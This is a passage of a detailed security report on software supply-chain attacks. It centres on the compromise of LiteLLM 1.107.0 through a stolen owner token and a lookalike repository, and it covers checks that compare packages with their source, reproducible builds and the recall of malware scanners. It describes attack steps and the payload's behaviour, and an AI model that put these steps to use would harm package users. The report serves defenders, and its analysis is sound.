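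Some early reports give a different origin for the tokens. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article from the day after the attack, says they probably came from the logs of a LiteLLM server that was open to the internet. That was the company's theory at the time, but Jensen and Wang's analysis replaced it a day later.

LiteLLM publishes from a separate repository called project-releaser. The attacker first proposed a change there to make the pipeline fetch its source code from elsewhere, but could not get it approved because few people could approve changes. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions and push the change directly. According to Cornelißen, the pipeline then fetched its code from `Berri-AI/litellm`, a lookalike of the real `BerriAI/litellm` with one extra hyphen.

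Until earlier that week, a release also needed a person to start it and a special account, locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, to approve it. The company then relaxed this rule to publish more often, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

Jensen and Wang say that an attacker with the owner's token could have removed the device rule anyway. They are probably right, but removing it would have been another conspicuous change to the settings. They think the attacker used several identities to avoid leaving such entries in the audit log.

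### What the release did and how long it was available

All seven wheels of LiteLLM 1.107.0 installed three extra files, which together contained a credential stealer and a backdoor. Both ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. The stealer took login keys, cloud credentials, browser passwords and the tokens of AI coding tools. If the machine ran LiteLLM's proxy server, it also took the AI providers' keys from the proxy's database. The stealer sent everything to litellm.dev, which does not belong to the real project at litellm.ai. The backdoor checked every hour for more code to run.

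Park (2026), in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, a Korean account of the incident, gives the exposure times. All are in UTC on 21 October.

| Where | What was malicious | From | Until | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | All seven wheels of 1.107.0 | 11:39 | 13:23 | 1 h 43 min |
| GitHub's container registry | Three images, under four tags each | 11:46 | 13:51 | 2 h 4 min |
| Docker Hub | Images under the same four tags | 11:46 | 14:20 | 2 h 33 min |

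The four tags were `v1.107.0`, `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable`. The last three move to new versions automatically, so even users who chose the "stable" tag could receive the malicious image. The images stayed up longer than the wheels because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to its Docker account. Customers who used the company's private registry were not affected.

The security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000, based on PyPI statistics, which leave out the container images. As in the earlier attacks, the download count does not show how many users were affected, though Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, says the attack is believed to have hit tens of thousands.

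There is better evidence that the stealer worked. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Wiz recognised this as "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI services on someone else's account. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

### Would a strict verifier have refused it?

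The malicious container images had valid signatures, so a machine that checked the signature on 21 October would have accepted them. The pipeline signed images with a private key that LiteLLM kept in storage. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* now tells users to trust that key only for images published before version 1.107.0.

The PyPI release probably had a valid attestation too, because LiteLLM had adopted Trusted Publishing, with which the standard upload step adds a publish attestation by default. Cornelißen reports that the signature and origin looked correct, but doesn't quote the attestation.

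Its main fields can be inferred from how the system works. The certificate names the repository whose workflow is running, which was `BerriAI/project-releaser`. PyPI accepts an attestation only if it matches a publisher the project has registered. The lookalike repository supplied the code but did not run the workflow, so its name would not have appeared in the certificate.

A strict verifier would therefore almost certainly have accepted the release. The signature was valid, the hash matched the file, and the repository and workflow were the expected ones. A verifier that accepted only `BerriAI/litellm` would have rejected it, but also every genuine release from project-releaser. The warnings PyPI introduced in November would probably not have appeared either, because the publisher had not changed.

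The certificate would also have recorded which commit of project-releaser ran. Anyone with read access to that repository could have compared the commit with the one used for the previous release and seen the new source address. But this means reviewing the pipeline again for each release, which no installer does.

### Why the March hardening failed, and what changed afterwards

Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists the changes the company made after March. The company ran security scans in isolated environments and moved releases to a separate repository. It also replaced its stored PyPI credentials with Trusted Publishing, made release tags on Docker Hub permanent, and signed its images.

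These were sensible answers to the March attack, but they did little against an attacker with an owner's access to the GitHub organisation:

- The separate repository was no barrier, because the owner's token worked there too.
- Trusted Publishing left no PyPI token to steal, but the attacker could run the trusted workflow.
- Permanent tags prevent changes to old releases, but 1.107.0 was a new one.
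- The signing step signed whatever the pipeline had built.

LiteLLM had also planned to add SLSA build provenance, which would have recorded more about the build. This record would have exposed the attack only if it listed every repository from which the job downloaded code and someone noticed the extra hyphen. GitHub's own provenance mainly identifies the repository that runs the workflow.

Revoking the master key in May would have blocked this route. Giving the agent platform a token that could only propose changes would also have limited the damage. The device-locked approval was the most promising of the release controls, but it needed to be somewhere a GitHub owner could not switch it off.

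After the attack, LiteLLM removed all but one member from its GitHub organisation and set out to revoke all its tokens, even those it could not confirm had been exposed. It replaced the image-signing key on 23 October and stopped using a stored key on 15 November. Each release run now gets a short-lived certificate from Sigstore, the same method PyPI attestations use, and the signature goes into Sigstore's public log. LiteLLM tells users to require the exact name of the release workflow, since a looser pattern might accept a signature from another workflow or branch.

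Keyless signing would not have stopped the October attack, because the attacker ran the real workflow and would have received a valid certificate for it. Its benefit is that an attacker who loses access to the workflow can no longer sign anything, whereas someone who has copied a stored key can keep using it for as long as any user trusts it.

The change also makes some checks harder. Google Cloud's Binary Authorization, which blocks unsigned images, can't verify LiteLLM's keyless signatures. Users who still run images from late October or early November have to accept the replacement key as well as the new certificates. The Kubernetes tool that LiteLLM recommends accepts an image if either the key or the certificates match, so anyone who obtained the replacement key could sign an image that passes until users remove that key.

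### SafeDep's comparison of the package with its source

A signature shows which pipeline produced a file, but not whether that pipeline used the project's public source code. Comparing the file with the public source tests this. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes how the security company SafeDep made this comparison for LiteLLM.

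SafeDep first had to find the right source. The public tag `v1.107.0` pointed to a commit from 06:59 UTC on the day of the attack, but the settings file in that commit listed the version as 1.108.0, so the tag was not an exact record of the code in the release. Git stores a hash of every file's contents, and SafeDep used these hashes to find a better match, a commit from 08:50 UTC. The attacker had evidently copied the public code less than three hours before publishing.

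The source distribution differed from that commit in only five files, and the wheels had three files that the public source lacked:

| Difference from the public source | Where it appeared | Also in clean releases? |
|---|---|---|
| A `readme` line in four `Cargo.toml` files | Source distribution | Yes, in 1.106.2 and 1.107.0rc2 |
| The line `data = "cook"` in `pyproject.toml` | Source distribution | No |
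| `cook.pth`, `cook.py` and `sitecustomize.py` | All seven wheels | No |

The added line configured maturin, the tool that builds LiteLLM's wheels, to include the contents of a folder called `cook`, which held the three files. No public commit contained the line or the folder.

The source distribution did not contain the folder either, and comparing only that distribution with GitHub would have shown one short, fairly innocent-looking line. The wheels gave much clearer evidence. Every wheel includes a list of its files, called `RECORD`, and in this release it included a `.pth` file and a `sitecustomize.py` that had no counterpart in the project. A defender could have spotted both without running or decoding anything.

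The four `readme` lines show why the comparison should include an earlier release. They were unexplained edits to build files, just like the malicious line, but SafeDep could dismiss them because clean versions had them too. A defender can follow the same steps for any Python package:

1. Download the wheel and the source distribution from PyPI's website and unpack them without installing them.
2. Get the source from a repository address recorded before the release. An address taken from the new release could lead to a lookalike.
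3. List the files that exist only in the package, and the files whose contents differ from the source.
4. Repeat this for the last trusted release, and set aside the differences that both releases share.
5. Find an explanation for the rest, starting with startup files, build settings and compiled files.

The check should also cover companion packages that a release requires. Version 1.107.0 required exact versions of two other LiteLLM packages, and SafeDep examined both and found them clean.

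The same method would have exposed several earlier attacks. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, cites LiteLLM's March releases as an example of packages that did not match their source. The first malicious Ultralytics release did not match its source either.

### Why harmless differences are common

An automatic alarm for every mismatch between a package and its source would go off constantly. Build tools write version numbers and descriptions into a package, and some generate whole source files. Maintainers leave out tests and documentation to keep downloads small. Some projects keep several packages in one repository, so its folders don't match those in the package, and others never tag their releases or tag the wrong commit.

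In Imtiaz and Williams's review data, about a third of the updates to popular PyPI packages contained files missing from their source repositories. That count excludes altered lines, such as the one in LiteLLM's build settings.

The XZ Utils attacker's altered build script was harder to notice because it looked like one more generated file. Comparing a release with the previous one reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because a project can have a legitimate reason to add a new generated file.

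Compiled code is harder still to compare with its source. LiteLLM needed seven wheels for Linux, macOS and Windows because part of the package is now written in Rust, which has to be compiled separately for each type of machine. The repository contains the Rust source and the wheel contains the compiled code, so they can't be compared line by line. SafeDep's comparison worked because the attacker had put the malicious code in separate Python files. To check the compiled part, someone would have to rebuild it from the public source and compare the results.

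### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it from the same source gets the same file, bit for bit. An independent rebuilder can therefore check a published file by building the public source with the same versions of the compiler and other tools, then comparing the hash of the result with the hash of the published file. If the hashes match, everything in the published file came from the source and the tools.

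It is best if several organisations do this on separate machines, so that an attacker who wanted to hide a change would have to compromise all of them, or the tools they share. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack. To find out why the files differ, investigators can use a program such as diffoscope, which unpacks both and displays the differences.

The rebuilder has to choose the source independently. Someone who repeated the LiteLLM build by following the altered workflow would have fetched the code from the lookalike repository and might have reproduced the malicious wheel exactly. A rebuild from `BerriAI/litellm` would have lacked the three added files.

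Ordinary builds often fail to match for dull reasons:

- **Times.** A wheel is a zip archive and stores a modification time for each file. Many build tools can use a fixed time instead, which they read from a setting called `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`.
- **Paths and order.** Some compilers write the name of the build folder into their output, and some tools process files in whatever order the disk returns them.
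- **Tool versions.** Another version of a compiler can produce different machine code from the same source. Some programs also adapt themselves to the processor of the machine that builds them.
- **Missing records.** If nobody recorded the versions of the build tools, a rebuilder has to guess them.

GPU software is especially difficult to rebuild and compare. A full PyTorch build takes hours and compiles code for several generations of graphics cards with NVIDIA's compiler. It also relies on libraries that NVIDIA distributes only in compiled form. A rebuilder can confirm that PyTorch used the same copies of these libraries but can't rebuild them without their source, so even a perfectly reproducible PyTorch would leave them unchecked.

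Debian has made the most visible progress. It records the exact tools used to build each package, and its developers have worked on reproducibility for more than ten years. In their regular tests, well over 90% of packages are identical when built twice under deliberately different conditions. Because these tests don't check the files that users download, Debian's developers also run rebuilders that try to reproduce the published packages.

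PyPI can't offer the same assurance, because it doesn't rebuild what maintainers upload. *An Empirical Study on Reproducible Packaging in Open-Source Ecosystems* (Benedetti et al., 2025) tested 4,000 packages from each of six ecosystems, including PyPI. Every package was reproducible in some ecosystems, and almost none were in others. Most of the failures came from the packaging tools, and fairly simple changes to those tools raised the rates to very high levels in all six ecosystems. Individual maintainers would therefore not have to do much to make their packages reproducible.

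Google's OSS Rebuild project, which began in 2025, rebuilds popular packages from PyPI and other registries and compares them with the published versions, ignoring differences that don't affect how the software works, such as file times and compression. A match is weaker evidence than an identical hash because someone has to decide which differences are harmless, but the comparison would still reveal an added startup file.

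ROS packages are in some ways easier to compare with their source than PyPI packages, because the ROS build farm works from public source and an independent rebuilder would know roughly which steps to repeat. But the farm adds the build date and time to each package's version number, and a rebuilder would have to copy that value to get an identical file. The rebuilder would also need the same versions of the package's ROS dependencies, which the main repository replaces with each update.

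The ROS project does not appear to publish a reproducibility rate or to run independent rebuilders for its official packages. Some robot makers instead build ROS into a complete system image with Yocto, a toolkit for making custom Linux systems. Yocto's developers test its core components for reproducibility, but those tests don't automatically cover the ROS packages a robot maker adds.

### When the public source is malicious

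Both checks compare a package with its public source, so neither can detect malicious code that is already in that source. Independent rebuilds of xinference would have matched because they would all have contained the same credential stealer. For XZ Utils, the checks could have exposed the trigger, but they would have missed the payload because it was already in the public source.

LiteLLM's attacker could have done the same by using the owner's token to change `BerriAI/litellm` directly. The published wheels would then have matched their source, though the change would have been visible in a repository that many developers and security companies watch. Using a lookalike repository avoided that scrutiny but left a mismatch that SafeDep could find on the day of the release.

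## Automated scanners for malicious packages

A package can't be compared with its source if it has no public repository, which may be the case if an attacker wrote it from scratch. Scanners examine the package itself, and they have to work fast because PyPI receives so many releases. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) reports 91,949 releases in 37 days of spring 2025, or about 2,500 a day, excluding packages without source code.

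Recall is the share of malicious packages that a scanner flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless packages that it flags by mistake. High recall and a low false positive rate are hard to achieve together, both for scanners of pickle files and for scanners of whole packages.

### How the main types work

The simplest scanners search a package for suspicious patterns. GuardDog, an open-source tool from Datadog, checks the package's source files and metadata against a list of rules. Some rules match code that runs other code, and others match links to suspicious web addresses. GuardDog lists each match and its location, so a reviewer can go straight to the relevant line.

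Such rules are poor at distinguishing harmful uses of a function from ordinary ones. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that 58% of GuardDog's errors in the main test came from its rules about running code. Harmless packages trigger these rules when, for example, they run a small file to read their own version number. PyPI's malware rules did much worse, flagging 97% of packages for using standard Python imports during set-up.

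Metadata scanners check a package's name, author, description and dependencies. They might measure how close the name is to that of a popular package, or check whether the author's email address looks random. Ryan and colleagues found 222 instances of a suspicious author identity in their 370 malicious packages, but they argue that metadata exposes only lazy attackers. Metadata scanning would help little against a hijacked package such as LiteLLM, which had the real project's name, authors and description.

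Scanners that use program analysis work out which functions call each other and where data goes, then report behaviour such as reading a login key and sending it over the network. This deeper analysis takes longer. In tests by Guo and colleagues, Hercule, which uses this method, averaged almost ten minutes per package, compared with 25 seconds for GuardDog. Program analysis also works poorly on code that a package decodes or downloads only when it runs.

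A sandbox is an isolated machine in which the scanner installs and runs the package. The scanner records the files the package opens, the programs it starts and the network addresses it contacts, then applies rules or a classifier to this record to determine whether the package is malicious. Mehedi, Jurdak and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *eDySec* that a sandbox, like the tools that run model files, can miss code that activates only under certain conditions.

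*PyFEX* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a modified Python interpreter that explores both outcomes when a program reaches a condition, such as a check for a sandbox. If the program fails because a server no longer answers, the interpreter supplies a stand-in reply and continues. It also calls functions that the program never called. In 90 days on PyPI, a scanner built on this interpreter found 212 malicious packages that nobody had reported.

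Trained classifiers learn from packages that people have labelled as malicious or harmless. Montaruli and colleagues' classifier turns each package into a list of numbers, including how often the package uses each of 215 security-related functions and how random its text looks. A model called XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, converts those numbers into a score. The operator chooses the score above which a package triggers an alert, and lowering it can catch more malicious packages but also raise more false alarms.

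The newest scanners use language models. CHASE (Toda and Mori, 2026) has a supervising model that plans the investigation and two assistants, one that decodes hidden text and one that looks up web addresses. It produces a verdict and a written report. PyGuard, by Guo and colleagues, uses a language model more sparingly. The model first describes the code as a sequence of actions, such as reading a file and then opening a connection. PyGuard then compares the sequence with 304 patterns from known packages, and uses the model to judge the package only if the comparison is inconclusive.

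Many tools combine several of these methods. MalPacDetector, for instance, uses a language model to design its features and a conventional classifier to judge whether a package is malicious. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), which compares 11 tools for the JavaScript registry, therefore groups MalPacDetector with the classifiers.

### What recent tests found

The best published results look excellent, but the figures are lower where researchers tested a scanner on newer packages.

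| Scanner and test | Recall | Harmless packages flagged | Were the test packages newer than the training packages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost classifier, standard dataset | 95% | 1% | No |
| XGBoost classifier, PyPI uploads from late 2024 | 69% | 1% | Yes |
| PyGuard, main test | 99% | 2 packages | No |
| PyGuard, recent packages | 94% | 5 packages | Probably |
| eDySec | 99% | 0.56% | No time order described |
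| CHASE | 98% | 0.08% | It had no training stage |

Montaruli and colleagues ran the clearest test of this effect. They trained their classifier on a dataset from autumn 2023 and first tested it on other packages from the same dataset. They then tested it on 122,398 releases published on PyPI between October and December 2024. With the false positive rate held at 1%, recall fell from 95% to 69%. Even 69% may be too high, because a malicious package that neither the classifier nor the public databases identified would have counted as harmless.

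The classifier's recall rose to 83% on uploads from spring 2025 after the 2024 packages were added to its training set. A registry that uses a classifier therefore needs to keep retraining it.

Guo and colleagues tested PyGuard mainly on a held-out fifth of about 23,000 packages. GuardDog caught 94% of the malicious packages in this test with 141 false alarms, while PyGuard caught 99% with two. On a separate set of recent packages, GuardDog's recall fell to 68% and PyGuard's to 94%. Guo and colleagues collected this set "through July 2024" and say it is newer than the 1 June knowledge cutoff of GPT-4.1, the language model they used. But some packages could predate the cutoff, depending on when the collection began.

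Guo and colleagues also ran PyGuard on 8,249 new PyPI packages. It flagged 233, and PyPI's staff confirmed 219 of those as malicious. This is strong evidence that PyGuard works outside a prepared dataset. However, the trial supposedly ran from March to June 2024, and OpenAI did not release GPT-4.1 until April 2025, so the researchers must have used another model or given the wrong year.

Toda and Mori tested CHASE on 500 malicious packages from a public collection and 2,500 harmless ones from July to September 2025. GuardDog caught 85% of the malicious packages and wrongly flagged 206 harmless ones. CHASE caught 98% and wrongly flagged two, both of which contained code that was insecure but not malicious. In the example Toda and Mori give, the package ran a file to read its version number, as did packages that GuardDog wrongly flagged.

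CHASE had an advantage in this test that it wouldn't have with a new attack. One of its assistants checks web addresses on VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many security companies. The malicious packages were already publicly known, so some of these verdicts existed before CHASE began, whereas there may be none on the day of an attack. In the case that Toda and Mori describe in detail, seven companies had flagged the address that the package contacted.

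The CHASE test also included too few harmless packages to measure such a low false positive rate precisely. Two false positives in 2,475 completed scans are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%. A registry that receives thousands of packages a day could therefore see anything from an occasional false alarm to several every day.

eDySec classifies records of what packages did in a sandbox. Mehedi and colleagues used 14,271 packages, half of them malicious, and kept 15% for the final test. Their best model raised 6 false alarms and missed 11 malicious packages. An earlier system from the same team had raised 34 and missed 52. Records of installation alone gave the weakest results, and combining them with records of what each package did afterwards worked much better. They report that classification takes 170 milliseconds, but this leaves out the time needed to install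 and run the package.

GuardDog's recall was 94%, 85% and 68% in the tests above, but only 7% in Montaruli and colleagues' test. Montaruli's team limited each scanner to a false positive rate of 1%, whereas the other two teams accepted however many false alarms GuardDog's rules produced. Recall figures are therefore comparable only at similar false positive rates.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

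A scanner can classify almost every package correctly and still produce mostly false alarms, because so few packages are malicious. Suppose PyPI receives 10,000 uploads, 20 of them malicious. A scanner with 99% recall will flag nearly all 20. If its false positive rate is 1%, it will also flag about 100 of the 9,980 harmless uploads, so only one alert in six will be correct. If the rate is 0.1%, it will flag about 10 harmless uploads, and two alerts in three will be correct.

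In eDySec's test, half the packages were malicious, and more than 99% of its alerts were correct. At the same error rates, eDySec would raise about 56 false alarms and 20 true ones on our 10,000 uploads, so only about one alert in four would be correct.

These proportions are close to the real ones. Montaruli and colleagues identified 216 malicious releases among the 91,949 from spring 2025, or about one in 425. In the example, recall stays at 99% when the false positive rate falls, but in practice a stricter setting also misses more malware. The table gives their classifier's results for those 37 days at four settings.

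| Maximum false positive rate | Malicious releases caught (of 216) | False alarms | Alerts per day | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 253 | 2% |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 26 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 4.7 | 53% |
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | 3.0 | 69% |

At 0.1%, just over half of the alerts were right, but the classifier missed 124 of the 216 malicious releases.

PyPI introduced a malware scanner in 2020 and abandoned it two years later because it raised too many false alarms. In interviews that Montaruli and colleagues cite, PyPI's maintainers said they could spend about 20 minutes a week reviewing alerts, at roughly a minute each. Montaruli and colleagues conclude that the 0.1% setting would fit within that limit, because the false alarms would take only about 15 minutes. But reviewers can't tell in advance which alerts are false, so they would have to check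 all of them, which would take about 33 minutes a week.

The 20-minute figure is probably out of date. PyPI now has a paid security engineer and, according to Mehedi and colleagues, receives more than 500 malware reports a month. Even at a minute each, those reports would take about two hours a week. The 1% setting would add about three hours of alerts to that, which a registry could perhaps have time for if it wanted to catch twice as many malicious releases.

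Computing costs are a smaller obstacle. PyGuard costs 2.3 cents and takes 34 seconds per package, so scanning 2,500 releases a day would cost less than 60 dollars. CHASE takes a median of 4.5 minutes per package, but it can examine ten at once on a single graphics processor, so it could scan about 3,200 a day.

Toda and Mori suggest using a fast scanner first and passing only suspicious packages to CHASE. This could considerably reduce reviewers' work. With the classifier at its 1% setting as the first scanner, CHASE would examine about 26 packages a day, and people would see only those it still considered malicious. But CHASE could not recover anything the classifier had missed, so the combination would have caught at most 180 of the 216 malicious releases.

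A company has an easier task than PyPI because it needs to scan only the packages it uses. Montaruli and colleagues tried their classifier on 584 Python dependencies of a large software company, which had 1,596 releases in the same 37 days. At the 10% setting, which had caught 91% of the malicious releases on PyPI, the classifier raised 46 false alarms, slightly more than one a day. That workload is manageable, but none of the company's dependencies was attacked in that period, so the trial did not test whether the classifier would detect a hijacked dependency.

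### Why old datasets give misleading scores

Attackers often publish the same malicious code under many names. Guo and colleagues extracted code from 8,543 malicious packages and found only 2,283 different pieces. If researchers split such a collection at random into training and test sets, copies of the same code can end up in both. A scanner can then score well by recognising code it was trained on, so its score is a poor measure of how well it would detect a new attack.

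The labels can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues found 112 harmless packages labelled as malicious in collections that other researchers had used. Careful labelling is slow. Ryan and colleagues needed 75 to 120 minutes to mark the malicious lines in a single package, so they labelled only 370 of the more than 9,500 packages in the collection.

Ryan and colleagues' dataset is meant to identify which lines of a package are malicious and why, so it has no scanner results. It sorts 2,962 examples into 47 types of suspicious code, which could help researchers check whether a scanner flags a package for the right reason. Ryan and colleagues also looked for types that tend to follow one another. The strongest link they found, between connecting to a mining pool and moving a file, rests on very little evidence because the sample contains only two mining connections.

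Hijacked popular packages are rare in these collections. Most of the malicious packages are small projects that attackers created for the purpose, while researchers often use popular packages as their harmless examples. Guo and colleagues chose nearly 12,000 harmless packages by number of downloads, and Montaruli and colleagues used a popularity and quality score to select theirs when they retrained their classifier. A classifier might therefore learn to treat large, well-kept packages as harmless and miss attacks like those on Ultralytics and LiteLLM.

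Counting features across a whole package makes small malicious additions harder to detect. In LiteLLM 1.82.7, the malicious code was a small part of an otherwise genuine package, so it would hardly have changed the totals. PyGuard avoids this by checking each Python file separately. But it doesn't read other kinds of file, so it would skip a `.pth` startup file like the one in LiteLLM 1.82.8.

Attackers also change their methods. In Ryan and colleagues' sample, `setup.py` contained 86% of the suspicious code. In 2025, Montaruli and colleagues' classifier caught 92 malicious releases at its 0.1% setting. Only 38% of these had their malicious code in `setup.py`, while 41% had it in files other than `setup.py` and `__init__.py`. Montaruli and colleagues think attackers may be avoiding the files that scanners watch most closely.

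CHASE reads only `setup.py`, `__init__.py` and the Python files that `__init__.py` imports. Toda and Mori justified this with an older study in which 88% of malicious packages ran their code at installation or import. They also tested CHASE only on packages that contained both `setup.py` and `__init__.py`. Its recall could be considerably lower on the packages attackers publish now.

Attackers can also test their code against a public scanner before they release it. To see how much this could help them, Montaruli and colleagues automatically rewrote known malicious packages without changing what they did. The XGBoost classifier's recall fell from 95% to 24%, and GuardDog's from 7% to 1%. Adding rewritten packages to the training data raised the classifier's recall to 87%, but only against the same kinds of rewriting.

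The benefit was much smaller on real uploads. On the late 2024 packages, the retrained classifier found six more disguised packages than the original did, but two fewer undisguised ones. Most of the malware detected in that period was not disguised in these ways. A registry would still be wise to prepare for more disguised malware, because rewriting code takes little effort and AI tools can do it well.

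### Why machine-learning packages are difficult

Ordinary machine-learning software does many things that scanners treat as suspicious, such as downloading models while running, starting other programs to compile code, and checking the machine's hardware. In Toda and Mori's test, GuardDog wrongly flagged packages that ran `gcc`, a compiler, and `lscpu`, which displays processor details. Guo and colleagues describe a harmless image-processing package that fetched an image and converted it to text for transfer. GuardDog and two other rule-based tools flagged it as malicious.

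These packages also contain code that many scanners can't read. PyTorch's wheels hold hundreds of megabytes of compiled files, and rules written for Python source do not apply to them. Wang and colleagues' modified interpreter can analyse compiled Python, but an extension written in C++ runs outside the interpreter's control.

A package may not contain any malicious code when the scanner examines it. PyGuard missed 19 malicious packages in its main test. Six of them installed code from elsewhere while running, and five hid malicious code in non-Python files. The other eight were clean themselves but, like the PyTorch nightly builds that required torchtriton, depended on a malicious package. To catch such an attack, a scanner has to check every dependency.

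Running the package in a sandbox helps with some of these problems but creates others. Code that needs a graphics card may never run if the sandbox lacks a suitable one. Without internet access, a program that starts by downloading a model may stop at that step. Open internet access would be risky, since the package could steal data or attack other machines.

Comparing each release with the previous one seems a better approach for these packages. If Ultralytics has always downloaded models, a scanner can ignore another download but should flag a connection to an unfamiliar server. *Preflight* (Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that makes this comparison for a particular user's program. The tool lists the functions the program uses from each package, and a language model writes a short test that calls them. The tool then runs the test on the old and new versions in a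 sandbox and reports only new behaviour.

Creating an image-recognition model with Ultralytics 8.3.41 caused the package to contact a new server and start a new program. Version 8.3.40 had done neither. The researchers saw nothing suspicious when they only imported 8.3.41, so a sandbox that stopped after the import would have passed it.

Preflight's verdict on LiteLLM 1.82.7 depended on which program used the package. Preflight returned a clean verdict for a program that used LiteLLM only to send requests to AI models, because that program never loaded the infected proxy module. It returned a malicious verdict for a second program that did load the module. The researchers had planned the first test in advance, but they added the second as an exploratory test when the location of the malicious code was already public. A user who installed the release after a clean verdict would still have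 the malicious code on the machine, where another program might run it.

Preflight also rated two other packages, ctx and DurableTask, as malicious. The DurableTask result is weak because the researchers had no suitable earlier version to compare it with. The rating was based on three network addresses, and two belonged to the sandbox. With only the third, Preflight's rules would have rated the package as suspicious, not malicious.

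The tool raised no false alarms on 100 harmless packages for AI and data work, a kind of package that often triggers ordinary rules. This is encouraging, but with a sample of that size, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. The language model wrote all nine tests for the malicious packages for less than three cents.

### Whether any scanner covers ROS packages

None of these studies tested ROS packages, and no scanner appears to be designed for the official ROS repository. A robot's operator can use existing scanners on its PyPI packages, such as LeRobot. Rule-based tools can search the Python source of a ROS package, but they would probably raise many false alarms, since robot software normally starts other programs and opens network connections. Many ROS packages are written in C++, which rules for Python don't cover.

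Training a classifier to detect malicious ROS packages is not yet realistic. No malicious ROS packages are known outside research, so developers have nothing to train one on and no way to measure its recall. The altered SROS 2 tool that Sakib and colleagues made is a useful test case, but one example is too few to train or evaluate a classifier.

Comparing the behaviour of successive versions could work better, because it doesn't need a collection of malicious packages. A sandbox could have detected the network connection that the altered SROS 2 tool made, if its test had created a keystore. For packages that control hardware, the test would need a simulated robot or recorded sensor data.

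ROS also allows more time for such checks than PyPI, because new packages normally spend two to four weeks in its testing repository. The August 2026 batch for the Lyrical release contained 501 new or updated packages. Even at ten minutes each, one machine could examine them all in about three and a half days.

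## Who noticed, how quickly, and what was done next

ROS keeps most new packages in its testing repository for weeks, but a malicious PyPI release can reach thousands of machines within an hour. The damage then depends largely on how soon someone notices the release and how well its users respond.

### What raised the alarm

The times in this table run from when the malicious version became available. The Ultralytics row covers only the first of its four malicious versions.

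| Case | What first raised the alarm | Time to alarm | Time to removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROS build farm, 2019 | Unclear | Unknown | Unknown |
| torchtriton, December 2022 | Unclear | About 5 days | About 5 days |
| XZ Utils 5.6.0, February 2024 | A developer noticed slow logins | About 5 weeks | About 5 weeks |
| Ultralytics 8.3.41, December 2024 | Users saw their processors at full load after updating | Under 12 hours | About 12 hours |
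| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, March 2026 | The malware overwhelmed a user's machine | 1 h 19 min | 2 h 32 min |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | Reports to PyPI | 1 h 45 min | 3 h 42 min |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, October 2026 | Unclear | About 1 h 20 min | 1 h 43 min on PyPI |

The ROS row is almost empty because nobody knows whether the intruders altered a package. For the October release, the alarm time is when LiteLLM itself became aware of the problem, shortly before 13:00 UTC according to Jensen and Wang. Someone outside the company may have noticed earlier.

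A programming mistake exposed the malware in the March release of LiteLLM. The startup file in version 1.82.8 ran the malware by starting another copy of Python. That copy read the same startup file and started another, and so on until the machine was overloaded. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* calls this an accidental "fork bomb" and says it is how the industry discovered the attack.

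An engineer at FutureSearch, a company that runs AI research agents, was one of the victims and investigated with the AI model Claude. Willison (2026) quotes part of the conversation. Claude inspected a fresh download of the package in an isolated container, found the startup file, and advised reporting it to PyPI immediately. According to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM made us accidentally make our product free for a week* (2026), one of the company's engineers flagged the release first.

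Woodruff disagreed that timely discovery depended on someone being harmed, arguing on the link-sharing site Lobste.rs that scanning companies had detected both the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks. This conflicts with FutureSearch's claim that its engineer noticed the release first, although scanners may well have flagged it independently.

The attackers' other March version, 1.82.7, had no startup file and so lacked this fault. If they had published only that version, the attack might have been noticed later. The Ultralytics miner and the XZ backdoor also disturbed the machines they ran on, whereas a program that copies some files and stops may leave nothing for a user to notice. The torchtriton program worked that way and went unnoticed for about five days, although the holidays may have contributed to the delay.

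The Telnyx and October LiteLLM cases are more encouraging. Both releases stole credentials, which uses little computing power, yet people noticed them within two hours. Security companies now watch popular PyPI packages closely, but a rarely used package, or a ROS package outside the official repository, would probably get much less attention.

The table also leaves out undiscovered backdoors, so we can't use its times to estimate how long a typical backdoor survives. The times probably make detection look faster than it is.

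### Reporting and quarantine at PyPI

Anyone logged in to PyPI can report a package with the "Report project as malware" button on its page. PyPI asks for a reason and a link to the suspicious file or lines in Inspector, a tool for viewing a package's contents (*Malware Reporting Evolved*, 2024). Selected security researchers can also send reports automatically. In the March attack on LiteLLM, PyPI received 13 reports through the button, which sped up its response.

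Administrators can then quarantine the project, and later restore or delete it. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) explains that installers can't find a quarantined project and its owner can't change it. Before 2024, the main tool was deletion, which is hard to reverse, so a mistake could badly disrupt a legitimate project. Between August and December 2024, administrators quarantined about 140 projects and cleared only one.

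Quarantine, as introduced in 2024, applies to a whole project rather than a single release. This makes no difference for most malware, because the project usually has only one release. For an established package such as LiteLLM, it also blocks the clean releases. PyPI accepted this drawback to keep the system simple, and a failed install is much better for the user than a malicious one.

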